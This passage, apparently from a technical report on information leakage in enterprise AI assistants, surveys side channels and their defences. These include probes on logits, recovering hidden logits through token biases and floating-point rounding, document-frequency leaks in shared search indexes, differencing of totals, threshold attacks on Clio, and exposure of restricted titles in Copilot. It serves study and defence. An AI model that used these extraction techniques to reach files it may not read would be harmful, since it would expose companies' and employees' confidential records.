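The row about people is the best test of how much an interface reveals beyond what was asked. With several hundred logits, the probes detected a person 90% to 92% of the time across the three models. With only the top 20, they did so 58% to 62% of the time. In the generated scenes, the top 20 revealed even less about the other objects. Probes for their colours, sizes, materials and shapes reached at most 57%, where chance is 50%, and two of the four properties stayed at chance for every model.

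In two of the tasks, a probe trained on as few as 100 queries beat chance, even with only the top 20 logits, and its performance began to level off at around 5,000 queries. An observer would therefore need pictures with known contents, and many queries to the same model, to get a fairly weak hint about each new picture. Someone who could ask many questions about one picture might be able to combine the hints, but Fedzechkina and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't test text documents, so their figures don't measure how much a model's logits would reveal about a merger plan in its prompt.

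### Rounding, truncating and adding noise

A developer can make a score less precise without removing it. Fredrikson and colleagues tried rounding confidence values, along with a more private way of training decision trees, and concluded that such measures could prevent their attacks with "negligible degradation to utility". Rounding interferes with a step-by-step search for a face because it hides the small changes in confidence that guide the search. If the confidence rises from 0.412 to 0.415, for example, the attacker sees 0.4 both times.

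Rounding does not hide larger differences. In the RAG example, 0.68 and 0.36 become 0.7 and 0.4, which are still far apart. A label is in effect a score rounded as coarsely as possible, so the attacks that need only labels show that no amount of rounding stops every leak.

Truncating a list of scores protects information better in some cases than in others. In the Apple study, limiting the observer to the top 20 scores cut the detection of people from 92% to 58% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but the probes still identified an object's shape 64% of the time. For image classifiers, *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024) describes an attacker who trains a model to reconstruct public images from score lists truncated in the same way, then uses it to reconstruct private images from their truncated lists.

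Adding random noise to a confidence score protects it less if the observer can repeat the question and average the replies. If each reply has fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 100 replies has an error of about 0.01. The system could add the same noise each time someone asks the same question, but the observer could then reword it. A system that adds noise therefore also needs to limit the total number of answers, as in the privacy budgets of differential privacy.

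If the system hides the scores completely, the observer has only the replies to work from. If it picks each token at random according to its probability, the observer can estimate the score by repeating the question. In the example about new managers, an employee who asked 20 times would expect about six "Yes" replies with the Heron plan in the prompt, and about one without it. If the system always picks the most likely token, all 20 replies would be "No", and the employee would have to find a question whose answer changes when the plan is in the prompt.

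The most effective defence in Gao and colleagues' tests turned the retrieved documents into short statements of who or what is related to what. This lowered the score of the attack that used only "Yes" or "No" replies from 0.75 to 0.52, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Rewording users' questions lowered the score to 0.56, and telling the model not to reveal retrieved information lowered it to 0.71. However, reworded questions may get worse answers, and the short statements leave out detail.

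### Recovering hidden logits from token choices

Some interfaces that hide probabilities let developers make a token more or less likely by setting a *token bias*, a number that the system adds to the token's logit before choosing the next token. A user can also raise the bias on an unchosen token until the system picks it, and the bias needed shows how far its logit was below that of the token originally chosen. Earlier researchers had recovered differences between logits in this way.

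The differences between the logits are enough to calculate every probability, but they don't determine the logits' absolute values, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 104, 101 and 100. In exact arithmetic, nobody could distinguish the two sets by applying biases.

However, computers round their arithmetic, and Chen and Gong (2026) showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that this rounding can reveal the level of the logits. In a common 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two, so sums just above 32 are rounded more coarsely than sums just below it. One example compares logits of 30 and 28 with logits of 29.875 and 27.875. Both pairs give the same probabilities, but with the right biases, the first token wins in one case and the second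 in the other, because the sums reach 32 in only one case.

If the observer knows the approximate range of the logits, the method recovers two logits exactly in at most 52 queries. Chen and Gong tested a broader version, which searches two possible ranges, on the small model Qwen3-0.6B. They ran it with three widely used programs for serving open models: vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. It succeeded on all 128 inputs with each program, after an average of about 119 queries.

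Chen and Gong have so far run the attack only on their own servers, and it is unknown how many commercial services are vulnerable. The method requires the system to always pick the highest-scoring token and the logits to stay exactly the same from query to query. The logits may vary on a busy server. When the researchers changed how many inputs the system processed together, 15 of 16 recovered pairs of logits came out differently. Their simple fix is to subtract the highest logit from all the others before adding any bias. This removed every difference that their test queries had exposed and changed none of the model's choices under 9,216 random biases.

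The new result matters most for protecting the model itself. Chen and Gong used the recovered levels to complete a copy of a tiny model's final layer, up to a mathematically equivalent form. For the Heron plan, the older technique is the bigger concern, because the differences between logits already contain everything the probabilities would show. Measuring these differences is slow but feasible, taking about 27 token choices for each word in the vocabulary in the test on the tiny model. A company that hides token probabilities should therefore also block token biases, or count the queries that use them.

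### What interfaces expose now

Fedzechkina and colleagues note that many commercial interfaces, including those for Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models, return the top 20 scores. This is true of older models. A user in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* posted a working request for the top 20 from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano.

Newer models give less access to token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log probabilities only when they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can still return them, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't because they don't offer that setting. Google has made a similar change. When J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* why the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with newer models, a reply on Google's developer forum said this was intended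 and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

Token biases have become less common too. A 2025 Microsoft documentation page lists both log probabilities and token biases as unsupported for reasoning models, which rules out attacks that depend on either. Companies that run open models themselves are more exposed. vLLM can return any number of logits, according to Fedzechkina and colleagues, so the company has to decide how many to show the user.

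Developers lose useful information when a service stops providing confidence scores. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, introduced log probabilities on Google's Vertex AI platform as a way to see alternatives to the model's output and build more reliable applications. For example, a company that sorts customer complaints with a language model might handle the clear cases automatically and send any that score below 90% to a person. In the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, the developer who started it had a classifier that requested five log probabilities per token, until the service began to reject the requests. The substitutes are worse, because asking the model how sure it is produces a number that may not match its probabilities, and repeating each question to see how often the answers agree costs many times as much.

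The case for hiding scores is much weaker if the assistant builds the prompt only from files the user may open and the company hasn't trained the model on restricted files.

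## Relevance scores, result counts and citation counts

Even if the model's prompt contains only permitted files, the search that chose them may have computed its numbers from every file in the company. Suppose the sales employee asks about next year's targets, and the assistant's answer reads "based on 7 sources" but lists only 5. The system probably counted seven matching files, then removed two that the employee isn't allowed to open from the list without correcting the count. Removing restricted records only from the finished results is called *post-filtering*.

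The gap could have a harmless cause, such as the display merging duplicate files, but the employee can check by changing the question. If "Aldermoor" produces a count of 2 and an empty list, while a made-up company name produces a count of 0, two hidden files probably mention Aldermoor. The employee can search restricted files this way, one word at a time.

Citation numbers can reveal restricted information in the same way. If the footnotes in an answer run 1, 2, 4, the system probably removed source 3 after numbering them. A file's citation count can too. Suppose the company's document library shows how many answers have cited each file, and the count for the redundancy policy, which anyone may read, jumps from 3 to 60 in a week. The employee can't read other people's chats but can now guess that many of them are about redundancies.

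### Subtracting one total from another

A total that is harmless by itself may reveal a single record when someone subtracts another total from it. This is called *differencing*. For example, an assistant might give bonus totals for groups but never for individuals. It reports that the 12 people in the northern sales team received £96,000 in total, and that the 11 of them who joined before March received £85,000. The one person who joined later therefore received £11,000.

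*SAFENLIDB* (2025), which covers language models that answer questions from databases, lists this technique as "aggregation inference". A filter that checks each question separately would allow both questions about bonuses. Offering only a fixed set of statistics may not solve the problem either. *DeSIA* (2025) presents an attack on fixed statistics and reports that even a limited number of them can put people's attributes at risk.

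A user can also compare totals from different days. If a company-wide count of files mentioning Aldermoor rises from 3 to 40 in a month, the increase reveals roughly when the merger talks became serious.

### How other people's files change a search score

Many search engines rank files by the words they share with the question, and give rare words more weight because they are better clues. To find out how rare a word is, the engine looks up its *document frequency* (df), the number of documents in the index that contain it. Wang, Grubbs and colleagues (2017), in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*, give a simple formula for the weight of a word in an index of N documents:

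idf = 1 + ln(N / (df + 1))

A file's score for a one-word search is this weight multiplied by the number of times the word appears in the file.

Suppose the company's index holds 1,000 files, and the employee saves a new one among them that contains the word "Aldermoor" once. A search for "Aldermoor" returns only the employee's own file, because the system hides any others. But the hidden files still count towards the document frequency, so they lower the score:

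| Hidden files containing the word | df | Score of the employee's file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.21 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.81 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.52 |
| 10 | 11 | 5.42 |

The employee doesn't need to know the formula or the size of the index. A made-up word in the same file would score 7.21, so a lower score for "Aldermoor" means someone else has written about Aldermoor.

Büttcher and Clarke (2005), in *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments*, discovered this leak while studying file search on shared computers. They used BM25, a more elaborate formula that also accounts for file length, and showed that an observer could still calculate exactly how many files contain a word. Their example is an industrial spy who tracks chemical names in a company's files to work out which chemicals a secret process uses. If the engine also scores whole phrases, an observer could in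 principle reconstruct a file by testing each possible next word, though this might take a long time.

Büttcher and Clarke examined desktop search tools from five companies, and only Apple's Spotlight let ordinary users search a single index of everyone's files. They suspected that Spotlight had the leak, but they couldn't confirm it because they didn't know its ranking formula.

They also showed that ranking order alone can reveal roughly how many files contain a word. An observer creates one file containing "Aldermoor" and 50 files containing a made-up word, then searches for both words at once. The rarer word has more weight, so if the "Aldermoor" file comes first, at most 50 files contain "Aldermoor". Repeating the search with different numbers of files narrows the range. In one of their calculations, an observer who could create 2,000 files would narrow the range for a word found in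 11,000 files to between 10,990 and 11,111.

Büttcher and Clarke call search results inconsistent with a user's permissions if any aspect of them, including their order, depends on files the user can't read. This is close to applying noninterference to search.

### The tests on GitHub and other services

Wang and colleagues were the first to demonstrate the leak on live services. They began by installing the search engine Elasticsearch and the database MySQL, each with two users sharing an index. In both systems, one user's documents changed the other's scores. The leak also appeared in five cloud search services: AWS Elasticsearch, AWS CloudSearch, Searchly, Bonsai and Swiftype. PostgreSQL, Couchbase, crate.io, Searchify and Google App Engine did not have the leak, apparently because they kept a separate index for each customer.

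In Elasticsearch, the researchers put the permission filter inside the query, so the engine excluded the other user's documents while it searched. The scores still leaked information about those documents, because the engine calculated scores using word statistics from the whole index. A company that believes it filters before searching can therefore still have this problem.

GitHub, which stores software code, was a harder target. It split its index into parts called *shards*, each with its own word statistics, so an observer could use a file to learn only about documents on the same shard. Scores also drifted as other people added and deleted files. Wang and colleagues tested whether two of their own files shared a shard by putting the same random word in both and checking whether the score fell. They created 1,026 repositories (project folders) and kept one document for each new shard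 they found. After 104 hours, they had covered 191 shards.

They then planted 50 random words in a hidden file of their own and tested for these words and 50 others. In 50 repetitions, they found every planted word and had no false alarms. They could also estimate how many hidden files contained a word, with an average error of fewer than three files for counts up to 999. Free public repositories shared shards with paid private ones, so an attacker would not have needed a paid account.

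The method worked best on rare words. Nearly every random string of four or five characters appeared somewhere on a shard, while strings of eleven or more never did. The method also required guessing each word. GitHub allowed 5,000 searches an hour, or 120,000 a day, so checking a million possible values on one shard would take one account about eight days. Wang and colleagues estimated under a day, which doesn't match their own figures.

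On Orchestrate.io, a database service, the researchers mapped 50 shards in 12 hours, and the same tests then found every planted word. On Xen.do, which searched people's email and cloud storage together, they found four shards, and most of their estimates were exact or off by one.

Xen.do immediately removed the scores from its results, but GitHub's web page already showed results in order without scores, and it still leaked. The researchers put two files of their own on one shard, one containing the word of interest and the other a random word. When they added the word of interest to a hidden file, the two files swapped places. In the Aldermoor example, the file scoring 6.81 would drop below the one scoring 7.21. The same test failed on Orchestrate.io because its scores also depended on the order of the words in the query. This was only a brief check, but one success is enough to show that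 hiding the scores does not reliably stop the leak.

### What has changed since 2017

These results no longer describe the current services. Orchestrate.io's owner announced that the service would close in March 2017. *The technology behind GitHub's new code search* (GitHub, 2023) describes a code search engine that GitHub built from scratch. The engine adds the user's permissions to each query and checks them again before returning results. GitHub doesn't explain whether a file's score can still depend on code the user may not open, and the Elasticsearch tests show that adding permissions to the query isn't always enough.

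Elasticsearch still has the leak. Its document-level security feature hides individual documents from some users, but Elastic's documentation page *Security limitations* states that the feature does not affect the index-wide statistics used in scoring. The page also warns that a restricted user could "count how many inaccessible documents contain a given term" and learn of words that exist only in those documents.

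Elastic has fixed some narrower leaks. Launchpad's *CVE 2021-22135* describes a flaw in older versions that let certain queries switch on features for suggesting words and analysing searches. Those features could reveal that hidden documents existed. In version 7.17.22, Elastic tightened the rules for word counts that include words with zero matches, because a word listed with a count of zero probably comes from a document the user can't open.

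Meanwhile, the attack has become stronger. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) tested Elasticsearch 9.3.3 and a related engine, OpenSearch 3.6.0. They found a second leak in searches that complete a word as the user types. The score changes if any hidden word begins with the letters typed so far, so an observer can recover an unknown word one letter at a time. Recovering a random ten-letter code this way takes at most 260 checks (26 letters in each of ten positions), while guessing the whole code at once could take about 141 trillion.

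In a test with 1,000 emails from the energy company Enron, Espiritu and Cash recovered all 10,179 different words in about 40 minutes without a mistake. In an index built for search-as-you-type, they could also recover every four-word sequence, which brought the total time to about six hours. In a smaller test with ten emails, they joined such sequences into long passages that were incomplete but kept the overall meaning.

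The researchers describe these conditions as a best case. The emails were all on one shard and never changed, and the observer could add documents, see scores and send almost unlimited queries. An employee who can only type questions into an assistant has far less control. When the researchers reported the problem, Elastic called it a low priority, which seems too low for companies that let users query the engine directly.

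A count can also leak through response time. PostgreSQL had passed the 2017 score test, but Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison (2023) found that it could take measurably longer to respond when hidden rows matched a query. Espiritu and Cash extended this timing test to recover whole records. In a test database of a million patients that limited each doctor to one clinic, they recovered 99.99% of the Social Security numbers in two and a half hours by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. They stopped the leak by reorganising the index by clinic and rewriting the access rule so that the database could use the new index. The timing test was still 100% accurate after either change alone, but no better than guessing after both.

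### Embedding search and hybrid search

Many AI assistants search by embeddings instead of words, and the document-frequency leak mostly doesn't apply to them. A similarity score usually depends only on the question's vector and the passage's vector, so other documents don't affect it. In the Heron record, the sales handbook scored 0.41, and it would have scored the same if nobody had written the Heron plan.

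This is no longer true if the system rescales its scores. Some systems divide every score by the highest one, so the best match gets 1. The handbook would then get 0.41 / 0.93 = 0.44 with the Heron plan in the index, but 1 without it, because the handbook would be the best match. Hidden files can also take up places in a fixed-length list of results, whatever the scoring method.

*Hybrid search* combines a word search with an embedding search, so word statistics affect the results again. If it combines the two lists by rank, it adds another leak, because a hidden file can lower a visible file's score. A common formula gives a file 1 / (60 + rank) points for each list. If the sales handbook is first in both, it gets 2/61, or 0.0328. If the hidden Heron plan is first in both and the handbook second, the handbook gets 2/62, or 0.0323.

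*Entity-Collision* (2026) reports this problem in a memory system for AI agents, where both searches ranked every agent's memories together. The developers fixed it by removing other agents' memories before combining the lists and then renumbering the rest. In their tests, one agent's results were identical with and without the other agent's memories in the store.

Hidden memories can still affect the results, although the developers consider the leak closed because the system uses only ranks and ignores the raw word scores. The ranks come from a word search that uses statistics from everyone's memories, and Büttcher and Clarke showed that such statistics can change the order of permitted files when a search has several words. Hidden memories can also push permitted ones off the end of each list before the system removes the hidden ones. A more thorough fix would be to search only the agent's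 own memories, with word statistics that don't depend on anyone else's.

### Counting only what the observer may open

The most reliable way to keep a count from revealing restricted records is to count only the records the user is permitted to see. An assistant that lists five sources should say "based on 5 sources" and number them from 1 to 5. The system can do this by counting the final list, or by applying permissions before the search (*pre-filtering*), as long as nothing else in the output depends on the original total.

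To keep scores from revealing restricted information, the engine also has to compute its word statistics from permitted files only. Büttcher and Clarke built a search engine that did this and measured its speed on a collection of 528,155 documents. After some optimisation, searches were 12% to 17% slower than with post-filtering when the user could open every file. When the user could open only 10% of the files, searches were 20% to 39% faster, because the engine had fewer files to score. The engine had to keep permission data for every file in memory, which could be a problem for very large collections.

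Giving each customer a separate index also works, but Elastic told Wang and colleagues that this could be too expensive for large services. Elastic also suggested turning off relevance ranking, or keeping sensitive words in fields that don't affect it. Sorting results by date reveals nothing about word statistics, but it is a poor way to choose passages for a language model.

### Taking word statistics from public text

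Wang and colleagues prefer to keep the shared index and take document frequencies from public text. The weight of "Aldermoor" would then depend on how often the name appears in Wikipedia, for example, so the Heron plan could not change it. Storing the statistics for all of English Wikipedia would take only about 250 megabytes.

To measure the effect on search quality, the researchers ran 150 test queries on a collection of about 530,000 documents, first with its real statistics and then with statistics from the Enron emails. With BM25, an average of 44% of the top five results were relevant with the real statistics and 43% with the Enron statistics. Most other measures didn't change. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested only one collection of ordinary English, and search quality was fairly low to begin with. Search quality might drop more for a company whose files are full of product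 codes.

In another version, the engine counts only documents that everyone may read. This would suit a company assistant, because files open to all staff contain much of the company's own vocabulary. According to Espiritu and Cash, neither version stops the autocomplete leak. The engine adds up the weights of all words that complete the typed letters, so a hidden word still adds to the total, even if its weight comes from Wikipedia. They recommend limiting completions to words from files the user may open.

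### Thresholds, rounding and noise

Some statistics have to include restricted records, such as a company-wide count of harassment complaints. Organisations often protect these with a *minimum threshold*, which hides any figure based on fewer than, say, ten people. Differencing gets around this rule. The two bonus totals described groups of 12 and 11 people, so both pass a threshold of ten, but subtracting one from the other reveals one person's bonus. A threshold of 100 would fail in the same way for groups of 110 and 109.

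An observer who can add records can also use the threshold to test whether other records exist. If the system shows a topic only when at least ten files discuss it, the employee can write nine files about Aldermoor, and the topic will appear only if at least one other file discusses it. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that used this idea against a local copy of Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising how people use its chatbot. Clio discards small groups of similar chats, so the researchers supplied one chat fewer than the minimum, and Clio kept the group only if the target's chat joined it.

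Rounding has a similar weakness. Suppose a system rounds counts to the nearest ten, with halves rounded up. The employee adds files about Aldermoor one at a time and watches for the count to change from 0 to 10. It should change at the fifth file, so if it changes at the fourth, the count includes a hidden file. Rounding relevance scores to whole numbers would hide the difference between 7.21 and 6.81, since both become 7. But if the engine still sorts by the exact scores, the order of the results will reveal which is higher.

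Random noise is a better defence against differencing. For a count in which each person appears once, the usual method for differential privacy with ε = 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The noise in the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of 2, so an observer who subtracts 109 from 110 learns little about the remaining person. This noise would hardly affect a count of 5,000 but would make a small count, such as "based on 7 sources", almost useless.

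As with confidence scores, noise works only with a limit on the total leak. *DPSQL+* (Matsumoto, Takakura and colleagues, 2026) describes a database query tool that combines all three protections: a minimum number of people in each group, added noise, and a running total of the privacy loss across queries. The tool includes the minimum because some organisations' rules require it, even when differential privacy already limits what a figure reveals.

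A query limit for each account is not enough if several people pool their results. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) tested this with noisy scores from an embedding search of a million passages. An attack scored 0.508 with one account and 0.582 with 20, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The gain was small and relied on internal scores that users wouldn't normally see. Still, a company that publishes noisy statistics should set one limit for the data and count queries from all accounts towards it.

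## Titles, citations and labels that show a document exists

A title usually reveals more than a count of hidden files does, because it indicates what a file is about. Suppose a source list includes "Project Heron: draft redundancy list", which the sales employee can't open. The title proves that the file exists. It also reveals nearly everything in the file except the names, including that the company expects redundancies connected with Project Heron, and that someone has started choosing people but the choice isn't final.

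Titles are informative because people write them to help colleagues find the right file without opening it. A system that shows a restricted file's title often shows a one-line summary written by the file's author.

### What the rest of a citation reveals

A citation can reveal a file's subject even when its title doesn't. The path `/hr/2027/redundancies/northern-sales/list-v3.docx` contains the year, the team and the subject, although the file's name is only "list-v3". If the authors are the finance director and an outside lawyer, the file probably concerns a sensitive financial or legal matter. An edit at 23:40 last night suggests that the work is urgent.

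Sensitivity labels can describe a file as well as protect it. A label can encrypt a document and add a watermark, according to Microsoft, and each organisation can choose its own label names. *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) gives examples such as "Market Sensitive" and "Personally Identifiable Information (PII)". An employee who saw "Market Sensitive" beside an untitled file could guess that its contents might move the share price.

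Calendar entries have a similar problem. According to Microsoft, the label on a meeting invitation in Copilot Chat covers the body but not the date, time or recipients. Someone who asks "What meetings do I have on Monday?" therefore gets an answer without the label. The person asking already has the invitation, but if they paste the answer into an email, the reader sees a meeting with Aldermoor's lawyers and no warning that it is confidential.

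Link previews can show a file's title to people who can't open the file. When someone pastes a link into a group chat, the chat software may fetch the title and sometimes the first lines. If it does this with the sender's permissions, everyone in the chat sees them. One of the five people on Project Heron could reveal the redundancy list by pasting its link into the wrong chat.

Chat assistants also write titles for conversations. If a manager asks for help with a letter, the assistant may title the conversation "Redundancy letter for northern sales team". The manager may not notice the title until a colleague reads it on a shared screen.

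### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT began showing the titles of other people's conversations in some users' chat histories. According to OpenAI, the first message of a new conversation may also have been visible to another user if both were active at about the same time.

ChatGPT kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, and its servers reused a pool of connections to that cache. Sometimes a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply. The reply then stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection could receive it. Usually this caused an error, but if the leftover data matched the expected type, the server used it even if it belonged to someone else. OpenAI made a change at 1 a.m. Pacific time that caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made such mix-ups more likely.

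The same fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few subscribers' details had actually reached another person. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said only that "a small percentage of users" had been able to see the conversation titles.

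TechRadar's *It wasn't just you, ChatGPT just fixed a 'significant' bug* (2023) suggested that people who saw only the titles of conversations wouldn't know what they were really about. That is true of a title like "Spreadsheet help", but a title about redundancy letters reveals the subject. The fact that most of the people involved were strangers probably did more to limit the harm. Inside a company, a reader could often guess who had written the conversation.

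This was a real breach, because users received other people's information. OpenAI fixed the software and added checks that cached data belonged to the user who had requested it. Such checks have to cover titles as well as messages, since exposing titles alone was enough to cause the incident.

### How a restricted title gets into an output

Restricted titles often reach users through a source list that the system builds from everything it retrieved. If one part of the software copies the titles of all the search results before another part removes the forbidden passages, the model never reads those passages and its answer won't reveal them, but the list will still show the titles of the documents they came from.

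Developers have a good reason to store titles with the text: a paragraph from the middle of a report rarely mentions the report's name, so a search for that name may miss it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a test in which each question identified a research paper by a short cue, typically two or three words. The search found only 30.6% of the needed paragraphs. Putting each paper's title in front of its paragraphs in the index greatly improved the search and also improved the answers.

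In that test, the added titles affected only the search, and the language model read the same kind of text as before. A company could copy this arrangement and get better results without showing any extra titles. But if it stores each title and paragraph as a single piece of text and gives that to the model, the model can repeat the title in its answer.

A title can't appear in the source list if the database never returns it. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites a test by Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) in which permission rules inside the database cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries.

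A file's title can also reveal restricted information. Microsoft's sensitivity labels can protect a file's contents, but Tony Redmond explains in Practical 365 that they have never protected its *metadata*, the details stored about the file, such as its title and author. Even when a label encrypts a file, the title stays readable so that people can search for their own protected files and lawyers can find them for an investigation. Copilot can therefore find a file by a phrase such as "downsizing plan" in its title, even if it can't read the contents.

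A restricted name can also spread through summaries. Suppose one of the five asks the assistant to summarise the Heron plan and saves the result in a shared folder. The assistant names the file "Summary of Project Heron: merger integration plan". The file normally gets the folder's permissions, so anyone with access to the folder can see its name.

Copilot can pass a label from a source to new content, but it doesn't always do so. Microsoft says that items inside a team or site don't inherit the label on the whole team or site. If Copilot summarises messages from a team labelled Confidential, the summary appears without that label.

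Microsoft's Channel Agent, an assistant for group channels in Teams, has a more serious gap. It checks the permissions of the person asking but not those of everyone else in the channel, so a summary requested by an authorised person could reveal a file's existence and contents to members who can't open it. The agent warns the person asking about this risk, and administrators can turn it off.

### Redmond's tests of Microsoft 365 Copilot

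Redmond's article for Practical 365, from around the end of 2024, describes a test with files whose label was supposed to block Copilot from processing their content. When asked about a sensitive topic, Copilot listed several of these files with links, adding that they were protected and that it couldn't reveal any details. Redmond had assumed that the files would be invisible to Copilot.

Redmond could open every file on the list, so this was not a breach. The label only restricted what Copilot could do with the text.

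Redmond then asked for a summary of a protected file. Copilot wrote one anyway, using the language model's general knowledge and a web search, and described it as a general overview. None of the main strategies it listed were in the file. A reader who missed that description could easily have mistaken the strategies for the file's contents, so text beside a restricted title is not always evidence of what the file contains.

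Copilot also described some files as protected even though they had no label. Redmond traced this to a setting that stops people from downloading files from a site. The word "protected" could therefore reveal how an administrator had configured the site, and might have little to do with the file's sensitivity.

*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Redmond, Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a later test that used an email about an invented "Project Bunny". Redmond labelled the email Confidential and sent it. A data loss prevention (DLP) policy, which limits what software may do with sensitive data, barred Copilot from processing anything with that label. When Redmond asked about Project Bunny, Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content because the item was marked as sensitive internal correspondence.

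This reply confirmed that an item about Project Bunny existed and that it was sensitive correspondence, even without including a title. Redmond had written the email, so again nothing reached anyone without permission. If Copilot gave the same reply to someone who couldn't open the email, that would be existence disclosure, but this test doesn't show that Copilot does so.

The post was mainly about a different fault, in which Copilot had been ignoring DLP policies for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported this on 21 January 2026. Redmond ran the test after Microsoft's fix arrived, so the reply about Project Bunny shows the policy working as intended.

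Microsoft documents that Copilot doesn't use the content of items that a DLP policy blocks, but that these items "still appear in the citations of the response". This is reasonable if the policy's only purpose is to keep text away from the AI, because the user can open the cited file anyway. A company that wants to hide the file's existence needs a different control.

In *Copilot and DLP policy behaviours*, an administrator (manojviduranga, 2026) wrote that Copilot appeared to return not just file names but also snippets of text from content that a DLP policy should have blocked. The cause might have been a delay, since Microsoft says policy changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. One post with no replies is too little evidence to show that the policy fails in general.

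### Hiding a file from search

A clearer example of search results revealing that a file exists came from SharePoint, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing files. One of its features limits a site to chosen groups and blocks everyone else, including people who previously had permission to open its files. But according to Microsoft, people with direct permission to a file could still see it in search results after they could no longer open it. If a lawyer left Project Heron and the company then restricted the site, the lawyer could no longer open anything there, but a search could still show that a file called "draft redundancy list" existed.

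Microsoft (2026) announced in July that search would begin to apply these restrictions. The change covers SharePoint search, organisation-wide search and apps such as Office.com. The announcement doesn't list Copilot, but Copilot uses Microsoft's search to find files, so the change probably affects it too.

Another feature, Restricted Content Discovery, hides a whole site's files from organisation-wide search and Copilot without changing who can open them. It used to make an exception for files a user had recently viewed, edited or shared. Microsoft (2026) announced the end of this exception in July and later moved the expected completion date to late September. In *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026), Redmond calls the exception a corner case and doesn't expect a dramatic effect from the change.

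However, Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* explains that the feature doesn't affect searches that start within the site, and that it may need more than a week to take full effect on a site with over 500,000 items. It also can't hide individual files, so the company would have to keep the Heron files on a separate site. An older tool, which limited search to 100 chosen sites, will no longer be available after January 2027, according to Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026).

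Redmond also suggests keeping revealing words out of the titles of sensitive files. This costs no money and protects the title wherever it appears, including in link previews. But a file called "list-v3" is harder for the five authorised people to find, and everyone who works with the files has to remember the rule.

### Why readers need titles

Hiding titles makes an answer harder to check. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), a study of chatbots' answers to medical questions, about 3% of citations had an error in a detail such as the author or year. Another 23 citations, all from Claude, matched no real publication. Readers can only discover such mistakes if the answer names its sources.

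This argument is strongest for sources the reader can open. The sales employee can't check an answer against a redundancy list they can't open. The title might still be useful, since it shows whether a claim came from a signed contract or from someone's rough notes.

A better argument for showing restricted titles is that people can't request access to a record they don't know exists. A new HR manager may legitimately need the redundancy list but lack permission because nobody has updated the access control list. If the search hides the file completely, the manager won't know to report the mistake. Two departments might also pay for the same market study because neither can see the other's copy.

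This argument is stronger for some records than for others. If everyone knows that the market study exists, the company loses little and may avoid paying for a second one. But the title of the redundancy list alone could quickly cause panic in the sales team. A company therefore needs to decide separately who may know that a record exists and who may read it. An access control list that contains only permissions such as "read" and "edit" can't record the first decision.

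### Full titles, placeholders and omission

When a system finds a file the user can't open, it can show the file's title, replace the title with a neutral placeholder, or leave the file out.

| What the system shows | Example | What it reveals | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full title | "Project Heron: draft redundancy list" | The file's existence, subject and status | Request that file by name |
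| Neutral placeholder | "A source you can't open" | That a hidden file matches the question | Ask for access without knowing the title |
| Omission | Nothing | Nothing, if the file has no effect on the rest of the output | Ask only if they already suspect that the file exists |

The user's question often supplies the subject that a placeholder is meant to hide. If the employee asks for "redundancy list northern sales" and gets a placeholder, they can guess most of the title. *SD-RAG* (2026), which presents a method for removing sensitive details from retrieved text, describes the same problem. If an attacker knows that a database contains only one John Doe and asks what misdemeanor he committed, the system might reply, "A man did not pay for his parking spot." The attacker can then link the offense to John Doe, even though the reply doesn't name him.

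A numbered placeholder reveals more than an unnumbered one. If an employee asks about Aldermoor, redundancies and the northern sales team, and every answer returns "Restricted document 17", the employee learns that a single file covers all three subjects. A placeholder should therefore have no number or other fixed identifier, and no date, author or label.

A placeholder reveals less if it can appear for several reasons. Microsoft (2026) replaced Copilot's messages about DLP policies with a standard notice that an organisational policy restricted some content. A labelled file, an external email or sensitive information in the user's own question can trigger this notice, so it is weaker evidence of a hidden file than the reply about Project Bunny. But Microsoft introduced it to make restrictions clearer, not to conceal files, and a user can still compare the replies for "Project Heron" and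 an invented project.

Administrators can now add their own link to these messages, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP for Copilot Customizes Data Access Messages*. The link could lead to a page that tells the HR manager how to request access without naming the file.

Of the three, only omission can satisfy noninterference, and only if the system leaves the file out of the answer as well as the source list. If the assistant uses the redundancy list to write a sentence and removes only the citation, the reader gets a claim they can't check. When every other sentence has a footnote, the missing footnote also suggests a hidden source.

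Even complete omission makes the assistant less useful. Microsoft warns that overusing Restricted Content Discovery leaves search and Copilot with less material, which can make results inaccurate or incomplete. A user may also take "I found no plans for redundancies" to mean there are none, when the assistant searched only the files the user can open.

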